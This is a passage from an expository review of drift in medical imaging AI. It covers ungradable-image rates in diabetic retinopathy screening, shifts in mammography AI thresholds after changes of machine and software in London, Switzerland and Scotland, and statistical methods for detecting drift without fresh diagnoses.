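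Out of every 1,000 images, the system rejected about 209 and flagged about 108 as sight-threatening, and about 73 of those flags were correct. A clinic that referred everyone with a rejected image would send roughly two people to a specialist because of a bad picture for every person it sent because of a sight-threatening result.

This ratio is for images. The ratio for patients could be lower, because staff can take another picture after giving drops. In an American study of a different system, EyeArt, giving drops when needed cut ungradable results from 12.5% to 2.7% (Grzybowski, Singhanetr and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Color Retinal Photographs*, 2023). The ratio for patients could also be higher, because one ungradable eye is enough for a referral. If refusals in a patient's two eyes were unrelated, 37% of patients would have at least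 one refusal.

### Trading errors for refusals

Checking image quality changes how drift affects a classifier. Suppose a classifier catches 97% of diseased eyes in sharp pictures but only 70% in blurred ones, and the quality check rejects 10% of sharp pictures and 90% of blurred ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 diseased eyes at a clinic where 5% of pictures are blurred and to 1,000 at a clinic where 25% are.

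| | 5% blurred | 25% blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Without a check: missed | 44 | 98 |
| Without a check: sensitivity | 96% | 90% |
| With a check: refused | 140 | 300 |
| With a check: missed | 27 | 28 |
| With a check: sensitivity on graded images | 97% | 96% |

The extra blur more than doubles the number of missed eyes when the clinic doesn't use the check. When it does, that number hardly changes, but the clinic gets 160 more refusals. The two clinics would look almost identical in a report that gave only the sensitivity on graded images. ARDA's check may similarly have helped keep its measured sensitivity high across 45 sites with different staff and several kinds of camera.

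Refusing to grade an image is safer than misgrading it only if somebody then examines the patient. Brant and colleagues report that the system failed to refer 0% of patients with severe or proliferative retinopathy. It graded four of them as moderate, which still meant a referral. A sensitivity of 97.0% with four misses implies that it graded about 133 of the 146 severe cases, so it must have refused about 13. These refusals count as successes in the 0% figure because the rules sent such patients to a doctor, but not everyone goes. In the primary care offices of the Temple programme in Philadelphia, 58% of patients who needed a follow-up had one. At that rate, five or six of the 13 would remain undiagnosed, though attendance in Tamil Nadu may be quite different.

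The quality check also has to detect the change. A new camera that takes sharp images in slightly different colours could pass every quality test and still shift the classifier's scores. In the Danish practices, the software rated no images insufficient, so bad ones went straight to the classifier.

It is unclear whether ARDA needs to refuse a fifth of images, because Brant and colleagues do not report how well it would have graded the refused ones. They note that each institution could in principle adjust the check, but a clinic that loosened it would need to know how many extra errors to expect.

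### How reassuring is the audit?

Brant and colleagues kept only images on which the three graders reached a consensus. The discarded images were probably harder than average for both people and the system. If the rule removed 50 severe cases, of which the system would have caught 35, including them would have lowered its sensitivity from 97% to 90% (164 out of 183). The true effect could be much smaller, but the exclusion almost certainly raised the measured sensitivity.

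The headline figures also pool four and a half years of data, so they are weak evidence about drift over time. The system graded about 133 severe cases in that period, or 29 a year. If all four misses came in the last year, sensitivity would have fallen from 100% to 86%, but the pooled figure would still be 97.0%. Quarterly sampling is a good way to look for such a fall, but with about seven severe cases a quarter, it would detect only a drastic one. Refusals are far more common, at about 50 a quarter, so a change in their rate would be easier to detect.

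The graders saw the same photographs as the system, so they could not correct for disease outside the frame. Brant and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made some disease look milder than it was. Their sample also leaves out patients whose eyes staff failed to photograph at all.

Staff of Google and Verily, the companies behind the system, co-wrote the study, so people with an interest in the result helped to decide which images to exclude. This does not make the numbers wrong, and few outsiders could have obtained a random sample from 45 sites. Brant and colleagues believe that theirs is the first large report of its kind on any approved AI device for eyes, and they urge other companies to publish the same figures.

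### Eight retinal cameras

The audit pooled three makes of camera, while *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* gives separate results for eight groups of cameras. The study used ARDA's algorithm on 19,408 archived photographs from the Thai screening programme. Its authors work at hospitals, though two also took part in the Thai accuracy study. Specialists decided which images were ungradable, and the shares in the table are calculated from their counts. Sensitivity and specificity are for gradable images.

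| Camera | Megapixels | Ungradable | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kowa Nonmyd | 2 | 43% | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| Kowa Nonmyd α-DIII | 8 | 19% | 96.6% | 95.1% |
| Kowa Nonmyd 7 | 10 | 15% | 97.9% | 93.7% |
| Kowa Nonmyd WX | 12 | 6% | 89.7% | 97.0% |
| Kowa VX 10 α | 12.3 | 14% | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| Kowa VX 20 | 15 | 12% | 91.9% | 96.9% |
| Kowa Nonmyd 7 | 16 | 28% | 94.6% | 98.2% |
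| Nidek AFC 210 | 18 | 22% | 98.4% | 95.4% |

The share of ungradable images varied sevenfold between cameras, while sensitivity varied by nine percentage points. Some of the difference in sensitivity is probably chance, since the lowest figure, 89.7%, has a margin of error from 76% to 97%. A clinic that chose a camera by the classifier's accuracy on gradable images would overlook the larger difference in how many images were ungradable.

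The cameras may not explain all of that difference, because each one photographed different patients. The Nonmyd 7 is listed at two resolutions, and the higher one had almost twice the share of ungradable images. More pixels are unlikely to make an image harder to read, so the patients, rooms or operators probably differed. Patients with ungradable images were also eight years older on average than the others.

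The algorithm's quality check worked better on some cameras than on others. It recognised 95.1% of the ungradable images from the VX 20 but only 39.6% of those from the Nidek, where human graders recognised 84.8%. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the algorithm did better than the graders on every camera. Yet the paper also reports its best AUC for this task, 0.98, on the Nidek. One of the figures may be a misprint, but both can be true if the check ranked the Nidek's images well but used the wrong threshold for that camera. In that case, about 500 unusable images would have gone through to be graded.

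All eight groups are conventional flash cameras. A newer type scans the retina with white LEDs, which gives a wider view and different colours. In *In-person verification of deep learning algorithm for diabetic retinopathy screening*, a team at Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok tested a screening model on both types of camera. According to Grzybowski and colleagues, the team had to use a separate algorithm for each. Sensitivity was 82% and specificity 92% on conventional photographs, compared with 89% and 84% on LED ones.

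### Handheld cameras at the door

Drift produced more errors when screening moved from clinics to people's homes. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a different algorithm, developed in Singapore on photographs taken through dilated pupils and sold by Zeiss. Field workers with little training went from house to house in 20 regions of India and photographed the eyes of 11,199 people with a handheld camera, without using drops to dilate their pupils.

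The algorithm identified 62.7% of the eyes with referable disease, compared with 90.5% in an earlier test on clinic photographs from Singapore. Only 29.6% of the eyes it flagged had referable disease. Its quality check rejected only 65.1% of the eyes that human graders found ungradable, so the algorithm graded the rest. Eyes needed a hospital visit if they had referable disease or if their photographs were unreadable. The algorithm classified 28% of these eyes as not needing one.

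The comparison put the algorithm at a disadvantage because it was given only pictures centred on the macula, while the graders could use every picture of the eye, so the paper calls its results a worst case. It also found large differences between sites, with more than 30% of images ungradable at some. The algorithm was less accurate in older people, but its accuracy did not fall in the same way with poorer eyesight. The paper takes this as a sign that the field workers' difficulties with the camera mattered more than cataracts and other eye conditions. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the study did not compare operators.

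### Independent tests

Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran the largest test by researchers with no commercial interest in the outcome (*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, 2025). They invited the makers of 25 systems, including Google, to have their software grade 201,438 screenings from north-east London. Eight took part, but Google did not. The London patients had received dilating drops, and the screening programme photographed each eye twice.

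All eight systems flagged at least 95.8% of patients with proliferative retinopathy, a severe form of the disease. They also flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy, depending on the system. An unknown share of these false alarms came from technical failures or images the software could not assess, because the study counted both as positive results. In most systems, false alarms became more common with age. Among patients who did not need a referral, Artelus's DRISTi flagged 25% of those aged 30 to 44 and 66% of those aged 75 or over.

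The London data also indicate how well the systems detect ungradable photographs. Human graders found about 5,600 screenings (2.8%) ungradable, and Rudnicka and colleagues report sensitivity with and without them. The difference implies that EyeArt flagged about 96% of the ungradable screenings and a system called MONA only about 36%. MONA also had the fewest false alarms in people with no visible retinopathy, so a hospital might choose it without realising that it had passed nearly two thirds of the patients whose photographs human graders could not read. Rudnicka and colleagues propose that human graders look only at the positive results, which would mean that nobody checked the photographs of most of those patients.

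An older American comparison tested seven systems on photographs from 23,724 veterans and found sensitivities from 51% to 86%. Retinal Physician notes that the systems were anonymous, so buyers cannot use the results to choose between them.

Use of Google's model is set to grow. Three companies working with Google aim to provide 6 million screenings in India and Thailand over ten years. The Nation Thailand's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (2025) gives the Thai share as about a million people. If one in ten screenings gave no result, even after eye drops and a second attempt, the clinics would have to arrange 600,000 further examinations.

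## Breast screening: changes of machine, software and year

Drift in breast screening has shown up mainly as false alarms, rather than the rejected photographs that were largely the result in the eye clinics. A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and a screening examination normally consists of four, two of each breast. The UK invites women between 50 and 70 for screening every three years. Two people read each woman's mammograms, and a panel settles any disagreements. Fewer than one woman in 100 turns out to have cancer, so nearly all the extra women flagged after a change of machine will be healthy.

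An AI can replace the second reader. It scores each examination and flags those at or above a threshold. The panel can overrule it, but its recall rate is still the share of women it flags.

### A silent trial at twelve London sites

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography software in two stages. The first used stored mammograms from 115,973 women at five National Health Service (NHS) services, mostly from 2015 and 2016, and counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. The AI flagged 54.1% of the women with cancer, and the first human reader flagged 43.7%. Specificity was 94.3% for the AI and 95.2% for the reader. The sensitivities look low because many of these cancers were diagnosed only years after the mammogram. For cancers found at the screening itself, the AI's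 sensitivity was 91.3%.

Between November 2023 and February 2024, the team connected the software to two of the five services, which have 12 sites across London. It scored 9,266 women's mammograms as they came in, but the readers never saw its answers, so it could not affect anyone's care. Each service had its own threshold, set on images from 2016. The team wanted the software's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's. After about two weeks, the team compared the two rates and raised both thresholds.

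| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old threshold: AI recall rate | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| New threshold: AI recall rate | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

With the new threshold, service 1 just met the target and service 2 missed it by more than three points. Service 1 met it partly because its human readers happened to recall more women in the later weeks. If their recall rate had stayed at 3.8%, the same AI rate would have been 2.9 points higher than theirs and missed the target.

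In live use, a threshold this far off would have used up much of the time the services hoped to save. The AI flagged 6.5% of women on the stored images and about 12% at first in London, which means up to 55 more panel cases per 1,000 women. Kelly and colleagues assume that each case takes the panel as long as five ordinary readings, so the extra work could equal 275 of the 1,000 readings saved by replacing the second reader.

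The human recall rate also changes with the mix of women screened, which affects its use as a benchmark for the AI. On the stored images, the first reader recalled 11.8% of women attending for the first time, who have no earlier images for comparison, and the AI recalled 7.1%. Among returning women, the rates work out at about 4.5% for the reader and 6.4% for the AI. With first-time attenders making up 14% of the total, the AI's overall recall rate was one percentage point above the reader's. If they had made up 30%, the two rates would have been about equal, with no change in the AI or the readers.

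### What had changed since 2016

Kelly and colleagues name several likely causes of the high recall rates: new machines, human readers who had become more selective, and a different mix of cases.

On stored images, the AI recalled 6.3% of the 77,840 women examined on Hologic's Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of the 4,692 examined on the company's newer Selenia Dimensions. This is a 73% increase, although Kelly and colleagues describe the effect of the machine as a doubling of the recall rate. The two groups were made up of different women, so the machine may not explain all of the increase. The AI performed about equally well on the three manufacturers' images overall, so a check by manufacturer would have missed the problem.

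The older machine had probably almost disappeared from use by the time of the London trial. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*, collected the settings of 498 mammography machines in the UK between January 2023 and February 2024. Of these, 126 were Selenia Dimensions and 155 were a still newer Hologic model, the 3Dimensions. None was a Lorad Selenia. A threshold set on images from 2016 was therefore set largely for machines the services no longer used.

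More selective readers cannot have raised the AI's recall rate, because the AI doesn't use their decisions as input. They widened the gap between the AI and the humans by lowering the human recall rate. The mix of cancers can't explain much either. Only 0.79% of the women in the London trial had a cancer found at screening, so even twice as many cancers would have added less than one percentage point to the recall rate. The mix of healthy women might matter more, since age and breast density can affect the scores, but the change of machine is the most likely main cause.

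### Why the ranking held up

The AUC, calculated separately for each breast, was 0.98 both on the stored images and in the London trial. A uniform rise in scores leaves the AUC unchanged, but even a small rise can add many recalls, because more than 99% of the women are healthy and many of them score just below the threshold. If healthy women's scores follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.3 standard deviations would raise the recall rate from 6.3% to 10.9%.

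AUC is also a coarse measure when a disease is rare. Of 1,000 women, about eight have cancer. If the AUC per woman is 0.98, a woman with cancer has on average about 20 healthy women ranked above her. An AUC rounded to 0.98 can lie anywhere between 0.975 and 0.985, which corresponds to between 25 and 15 healthy women. The first human readers recalled about 47 women per 1,000 in the later weeks, so a difference of ten would matter to a service.

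The London trial included 73 cancers, so the margin of error on the AUC is roughly 0.02 either way. The result is good evidence that the AI's ranking did not collapse between 2016 and 2023, but it could have become somewhat worse without detection. The follow-up lasted only three months, and nobody acted on the AI's flags, so a cancer that only the AI had spotted would usually have counted as a false alarm. Kelly and colleagues rescored the stored images using the same short follow-up, which makes the comparison between the two periods fair.

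Several members of the team work for Google. They had no commercial reason to publish recall rates two to three times as high as the human readers', which makes those figures more believable.

### Three machines in one Swiss programme

In London the machines changed over several years, while a screening programme in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen used three makes at the same time. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran ProFound AI, a commercial AI that scores each examination from 0 to 100, on 22,673 examinations from 2022 and 2023. They counted 115 cancers found at screening and 15 more diagnosed within the following year.

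The team set a single threshold of 23 for all the machines together and a separate threshold for each machine. It chose each threshold to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity, a rule called the Youden index.

| | Siemens Inspiration | Philips L50 | GE Pristina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
| Cancers | 74 | 35 | 21 |
| Median score, all women | 10 | 3 | 8 |
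| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 28 | 74 |
| **One threshold for all** | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Women flagged | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Sensitivity | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Specificity | 76.9% | 95.4% | 77.6% |
| **A threshold for each machine** | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Women flagged | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Sensitivity | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |
| Specificity | 87.6% | 92.0% | 83.1% |

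With one threshold for all the machines, the AI missed 12 of the 35 cancers on the Philips machine and flagged nearly a quarter of the women screened on the Siemens. With a separate threshold for each machine, it missed eight on the Philips. Across all the machines, it flagged about 1,340 fewer women and found two more cancers than with the single threshold. It still flagged 12.7% of women, about twice the 6.3% whose cases went to the programme's panel of radiologists under ordinary double reading.

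The Youden index is a questionable way to choose a screening threshold because it gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. With 130 cancers and 22,543 healthy women, one percentage point of sensitivity is 1.3 cancers and one percentage point of specificity is 225 false alarms. Maximising the index therefore means accepting up to about 170 false alarms to detect one more cancer. A programme might reasonably prefer a different ratio, and its best thresholds would then differ from those in the table.

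The median score for all women was 10 on the Siemens machine and 3 on the Philips, while the median for cancers was 75 on the Siemens and 28 on the Philips. This looks more like multiplication by about a third than subtraction of a constant. Both kinds of change preserve the order of the scores, so a new threshold can correct either. But a radiologist who sees the number itself may misinterpret it, because a score of 28 is typical of a cancer on the Philips, whereas three quarters of the screen-detected cancers on the Siemens scored 56 or more. Blum and colleagues note that neither the programme nor its radiologists knew about these differences beforehand, although the AI's licence covered all three machines.

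### Moved scores or lost information?

Blum and colleagues conclude that the AI did poorly on the Philips machine even with a threshold set for that machine. If the change of machine had only shifted the scores, that threshold should have restored the performance seen on the Siemens. It seems not to have done so, since sensitivity was 77.1% on the Philips and 87.8% on the Siemens, but part of that gap arises because the Philips threshold produced fewer false alarms.

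The table allows a fairer comparison of the two machines, at the same specificity. The team chose a threshold of 16 for the Philips machine because it gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, 169.1%. At the Siemens specificity of 87.6%, sensitivity on the Philips could therefore be at most 81.5%, or 28 of the 35 cancers. At the Siemens sensitivity, the software would have found about 31. It does seem to rank the Philips images less well, but the evidence is a difference of about three cancers, which could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for the 77.1% sensitivity runs from 59.9% to 89.6%.

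Most of the failure at the common threshold thus came from a shift in scores. The remaining misses probably occurred because the AI could not use information that was in the images, since radiologists had found all eight of the cancers it still missed on the Philips machine. Its maker, iCAD, told the team that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Training on more Philips images might therefore help, though sharper images might not.

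Even these conclusions are tentative, because Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same women, which tends to make thresholds look better than they are. They had too few cancers to set some aside for a separate test. Each site also had only one machine at a time, so a difference between machines could partly be a difference between sites. After the team adjusted for age, breast density, family history, previous surgery and whether it was the woman's first screening, the average Philips score was still about ten points lower than the others. Differences between the women therefore probably do not explain the whole gap, but the adjustment could not account for how staff at each site positioned the breast. One site changed its machine during the study, and comparing its images before and after the change would hold more of these factors constant.

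A model trained on images from one make of machine can rank images from another make very poorly. Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, trained networks to recognise the densest quarter of breasts, which are harder to read and carry a higher risk of cancer. The network trained on Hologic images had an AUC of 0.98 on other Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens images and 0.56 on GE images. An AUC of 0.56 is barely better than guessing, and changing the decision threshold cannot improve it.

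The GE images still contained the information a network needs, since one trained on GE images had an AUC of 0.97 on them. Its AUC was no more than 0.68 on Hologic and Siemens images. The drop may be due to pixel size, which is 0.07 mm for Hologic and Siemens and 0.1 mm for GE. A spot 0.7 mm wide is ten pixels across on a Hologic image and seven on a GE one, and a network that learned to detect patterns at one scale may miss them at another. The makers also process images differently, and Hickman and colleagues could not separate the two possible causes.

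A network trained on equal numbers of images from all three makes did best overall. It was about as good on Hologic images as the network trained only on those, despite training on a third as many of them. These research models were each trained on images from about 2,200 women and were much smaller than the commercial systems, so the losses may differ in size in commercial systems.

Hickman and colleagues also trained five more Hologic networks on separate sets of women to check whether luck in training could explain the results. Their AUCs ranged only from 0.974 to 0.982, but this was on Hologic images, the make they were trained on. D'Amour and colleagues had found that copies of a network can score similarly on familiar images but vary more on unfamiliar ones, so another Hologic network might have scored noticeably more or less than 0.56 on the GE images.

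### A software upgrade in Scotland

An AI's scores can shift even when a screening service keeps the same machines. In north-east Scotland, researchers ran a commercial AI called Mia on 55,916 examinations from 2016 to 2019, all taken on one model of machine, the Selenia Dimensions. At the vendor's standard threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled, although its AUC was 0.95. The vendor had earlier calibrated Mia on several machines, including the older Lorad Selenia. Google's AI, from a different company, also erred toward recalling more women on the Dimensions than on the Lorad Selenia.

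The vendor then set a threshold for this service, and Mia's recall rate turned out to jump on each of four machines on the date the service upgraded that machine's software. The monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% before the upgrades and between 24% and 39% afterwards. The first human reader's sensitivity and specificity hardly changed.

This is some of the best evidence on temporal drift from any working service. The AI stayed the same throughout, and because the upgrades took place at different times, a change in the women screened or in the season cannot easily explain four separate jumps.

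According to Mackenzie and colleagues, the upgrade changed the sharpness of the images in a way that people could hardly see. They attribute a roughly fourfold rise in recalls to version 1.10, and the changes they list for it include a higher X-ray dose for small breasts and a new way of handling the breast's edge in the images. The Scottish researchers reported a threefold rise after a move from version 1.7 to 1.8. The version numbers may refer to different parts of the system.

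With separate thresholds for the old software (0.27) and the new (0.43), Mia's overall recall rate fell to 13.0% on examinations not used to set the thresholds. It flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening, compared with 261 for the first human reader. Most of the drop in performance therefore came from a shift in Mia's scores. But its recall rate was still more than twice the reader's 5.4%, and raising the thresholds enough to match the reader would have made Mia miss some of those 277 cancers.

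### When an update helps one model and harms another

New software can also make the images more informative. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, studied shear wave elastography, an ultrasound technique that measures how fast a vibration travels through a lump in the breast. The vibration travels faster through stiff tissue, and cancers tend to be stiff. They trained several models on 1,288 cases from the original software, then tested them on 385 patients whom a doctor had measured with both the original and an updated version, which could register higher speeds. With the update, the average of the first measurement rose from 2.95 to 4.80 metres per second.

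| Model | AUC, original software | AUC, updated software |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| XGBoost | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| MARS | 0.894 | 0.847 |

The patients were the same, so the change of software is the most likely cause of all three differences, although the fall for MARS was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Cai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models' structures explain why the change affected them differently. In a logistic regression, a higher speed always moves the score in the same direction, so the order holds even for speeds that never occurred in training. MARS joins several straight lines with different slopes. If the last line slopes downwards, the stiffest lumps get lower scores than moderately stiff ones, and the ranking becomes less accurate.

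The updated software raised the AUC but did not improve every decision. Cai and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which counts the cancers a model finds and subtracts a penalty for false alarms, for different levels of risk at which a doctor might act. For the logistic regression, the updated software gave a higher net benefit at risk levels from 19% to 61% and from 67% to 89%. A clinic that biopsied every lump with a predicted risk above 10% would have seen no such gain. The models used measured speeds and patient data such as age, not the image itself, so the results are only a rough guide to how a software update affects an image classifier.

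The AI software also changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a mammography AI that gives scores up to 10. The older version gave a 10 to 87.1% of 737 cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. The share hardly changed for 200 cancers that appeared between screenings (45.0% and 44.5%). A uniform rise in scores would probably have increased both figures, so the newer version seems to have become better at recognising cancers that radiologists also find. A service that flags every 10 would still need to check its recall rate after the update, in case more healthy women now get that score.

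### A threshold for every machine and version

Separate thresholds worked reasonably well in Scotland and Switzerland, but a national programme would need many of them. The audit by Mackenzie and colleagues found seven models of machine in use in the UK, each with two to seven software versions, for a total of 36 combinations. Settings varied further within a version. The dose on Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the maker's standard, and all five centres with Fujifilm machines processed their images differently. The team read these settings from test images of a plastic breast and did not run an AI on the images, so many of the differences may be harmless.

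Setting a threshold by sensitivity also requires confirmed cancers. The Scottish researchers gave the vendor 200 for the first calibration. At eight cancers per 1,000 women, a service has to screen 25,000 women to find that many, and two of the five services in the NHS study screened fewer than 30,000 a year. Mackenzie and colleagues also examined one hospital physics department's records of 26 Hologic machines, in which some software versions stayed in use for only a year or two. A service could therefore finish collecting the cases it needs shortly before the next upgrade.

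Measuring a recall rate requires no diagnoses. In the London trial, service 1 screened 1,358 women in the first weeks, enough to measure the AI's recall rate to within about two percentage points. Wagner, Cockmartin and colleagues (2025), in *A practical work around for breast density distribution discrepancies between mammographic images*, propose a similar approach for software that measures breast density. They match percentiles so that the same share of women counts as having dense breasts on every make of machine. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, correct an AI's scores automatically.

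Matching the share of women classed as having dense breasts across machines assumes that the women examined on each are alike, and they may not be. In the data of Hickman and colleagues, the densest quarter of breasts began at a density of 11.5% on Siemens machines and 9.4% on Hologic ones. The women examined on the Siemens machines were also two years older on average and had thinner breasts. Matching the shares would correct an error if the machine caused the difference in density. But if the women examined on the Siemens machines really had denser breasts, matching would introduce an error, because some women at higher risk would no longer count as having dense breasts.

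Blum and colleagues point out that even perfect thresholds would be hard to use. Radiologists usually read images from several machines in one sitting, and would have to remember that a score of 20 is a flag on the Philips machine but not on the Siemens. They suggest that a programme could buy the same machine for every site, or stop using the AI on a machine where it does badly. The second option would leave both readings to people at the sites with the Philips machine.

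## Monitoring studies: detecting drift without fresh diagnoses

A breast-screening service can count on the same day how many women its AI flagged, but it may take years to learn which of the others had cancer. Jones and Farrow (2025), in *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift in deployed machine learning*, explain that routine checks against the final diagnosis are impractical because staff would have to track each patient through years of care and sometimes arrange tests the patient would not otherwise have. Some patients never receive a final diagnosis, because those the classifier clears often have no further tests.

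Faster labels have their own problems. A program can extract them from doctors' reports, but in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) point out that drift can make the program less accurate too. They also warn about small samples that specialists label by hand. Suppose 10% of a model's alerts are wrong for men and 20% for women, and each month a hospital checks the alerts of 90 men and 10 women, to match its patients. The measured error rate is 11%. If the hospital's patients become 90% women but the sample stays the same, the measured rate stays at 11% while the true rate rises to 19%.

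Even with prompt and perfect labels, a service would have few sick patients to count. Suppose it screens 5,000 women a month, of whom 8 in 1,000 have cancer, and the AI finds 34 of the 40 cancers. The two margins of error (at 95% confidence) are:

sensitivity of 85%: 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 40) = 11 percentage points

recall rate of 5%: 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 5,000) = 0.6 percentage points

A month's figures could not distinguish a sensitivity of 75% from one of 95%. Narrowing the margin of error to three percentage points would take about 544 cancers, or nearly 14 months of screening, plus the wait for the diagnoses. The recall rate can be estimated far more precisely, but it also varies from week to week with the mix of women screened, as it did in the London trial.

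Monitoring without diagnoses therefore uses images and scores, which the hospital has in quantity. Each method compares recent images or scores with a reference set. Ideally, the reference images come from the data the developers used to validate the model, but a hospital that buys a commercial product can rarely get them. If it uses images from its own first months of use instead, the comparison cannot reveal setting drift.

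### Comparing new images with old ones

One common method starts by running every image through a network that turns it into a list of features. A statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then measures how far apart the two sets of features are:

MMD² = average similarity within the new set + average similarity within the reference set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

The similarity of two images is 1 if their features are identical and approaches 0 as the features move apart. If the average similarity is 0.6 both within each set and between the two sets, the result is 0. If the average similarity between the sets falls to 0.5, the result is 0.2.

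Two samples from the same source will also differ slightly by chance, so the next step is to find out how large a chance difference can be. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) pooled 200 reference images and 200 new ones. They made 999 random splits of the pool into two groups of 200 and recalculated the statistic for each split. If nine of the splits give a difference at least as large as the original difference, the p-value is (1 + 9) ÷ (1 + 999), or 0.01. The usual rule is to raise an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05.

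That rule gives a false alarm in about one check in 20 when nothing has changed. A hospital that ran it every week would get two or three false alarms a year for each algorithm. If it monitored 17 algorithms, as the Mayo Clinic does, somebody would have to investigate about 44 false alarms a year.

### COVID-19 at a Canadian hospital group

Kore and colleagues ran an early test on real temporal drift, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario. In March 2020, COVID-19 brought in patients with a previously uncommon pattern of lung damage, while patients with other diseases stayed away. The team repeatedly compared 500 recent images with 500 older ones, using both image features and the outputs of a classifier for 14 findings.

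The classifier's average AUC hardly changed during the first wave, but the comparison of images and outputs detected the wave's start and end after a delay. The stable AUC does not show that the classifier was safe to use on COVID-19 patients. It measured only how well the classifier ranked cases for its 14 findings, such as fluid on the lung, and COVID-19 was not one of them.

The team also simulated smaller changes by replacing part of the new set with images from one type of patient. With 4,000 images in each set, the method detected the change when 5% of the new set was replaced with images from patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it detected the change only at 30%. One reason may be that young patients were 6% of the total, so adding 5% nearly doubled their share. This can't be the whole explanation, because extra inpatients were easier to detect than extra outpatients,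 even though inpatients were already the larger group.

Detection depended heavily on sample size. When the team replaced some of the images with X-rays of men, sets of 500 images never produced an alarm, and sets of 4,000 did so only when 40% were replaced. A department that takes 50 chest X-rays a day would need 80 days to collect 4,000. The large change in March 2020 was detectable with 500, so a small hospital can expect this method to detect large, sudden changes but not gradual ones.

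The experiment provides less evidence about hardware drift because Kore and colleagues kept only images from the ten most used machines, which took about 98% of the X-rays. This excluded most rare or newly installed machines.

### Two hospitals that looked different

An alarm from such a test shows that the images have changed, but the classifier may not be making more mistakes. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, found a clear example in the tumour slides from five hospitals that *WILDS* also used. They tested a foundation model that compares each patch of tissue with short descriptions of a tumour patch and a normal patch. The reference images came from three hospitals with the same scanner, and the other two hospitals each had a different one.

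| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Hamamatsu | Philips |
| Difference from reference (MMD) | About 25 times normal variation | About 25 times normal variation |
| Difference from reference (Mahalanobis distance) | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

By one of the measures, the hospital where accuracy did not fall differed from the reference twice as much as the hospital where it fell severely. A monitoring team that used this measure to decide where to send its experts would have chosen the wrong hospital.

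The last row shows the remedy that Guan and Zhou propose. Their index doubles each score's distance from 0.5 and averages the results, so a score of 0.8 contributes 0.6 and a score of 0.53 contributes 0.06. At hospital 4, many scores had moved towards 0.5. The index pointed in the right direction in all 40 batches of images tested, but these came from only two hospitals, so they amount to two cases. Half the images in every batch also showed tumour. In ordinary use, the index could rise because more patients were obviously healthy, even while the model got worse at the difficult cases.

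Badea and colleagues showed why image features can change without affecting the diagnosis. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of two features, with weights 1 and −1. An image with features 3 and 1 scores 2, and so does an image with features 8 and 6. A test that compares features would detect a large change even though the scores are the same.

Their chest X-ray networks had 1,024 features and one score for each of the five findings studied, so the features could move in 1,019 independent directions without changing any of those scores. When the team moved the features in directions that left every output of the network unchanged, comparing features raised an alarm in all six trials and comparing scores in none. With 30 ordinary changes, such as blur, noise and rotation, comparing features raised an alarm in 97% of trials and comparing scores in 52%. On unaltered images, each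 test gave false alarms in 3% of trials for one network and 7% for the other. Each false-alarm rate comes from 30 trials, so the true rate behind the 7% could be from about 1% to 22%.

Which signal predicted harm better depended on the kind of harm. The average change in the stated probabilities best predicted a worse Brier score (the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome). Its typical error was 0.007, compared with 0.015 for always guessing the average loss. For a loss of AUC, the same signal did worse than guessing the average, and the comparison of features did best. Both networks had AUCs below the team's minimum of 0.75, and all the changes were simulated, so the percentages may not apply to real scanners. The result with unchanged scores doesn't depend on how good the networks are, and the team reproduced it on two better ones.

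### Watching the scores

Scores are easier to monitor than images because each image has only a few scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest difference between two sets in the share of images below any given score. Suppose 80% of reference images score below 0.3 but only 72% of new ones do, and the gap is smaller at every other score. With 1,000 images in each set, a gap of more than about six points is significant, so this eight-point gap raises an alarm. With 250 in each, the threshold rises to about 12 points, and the same gap doesn't raise one.

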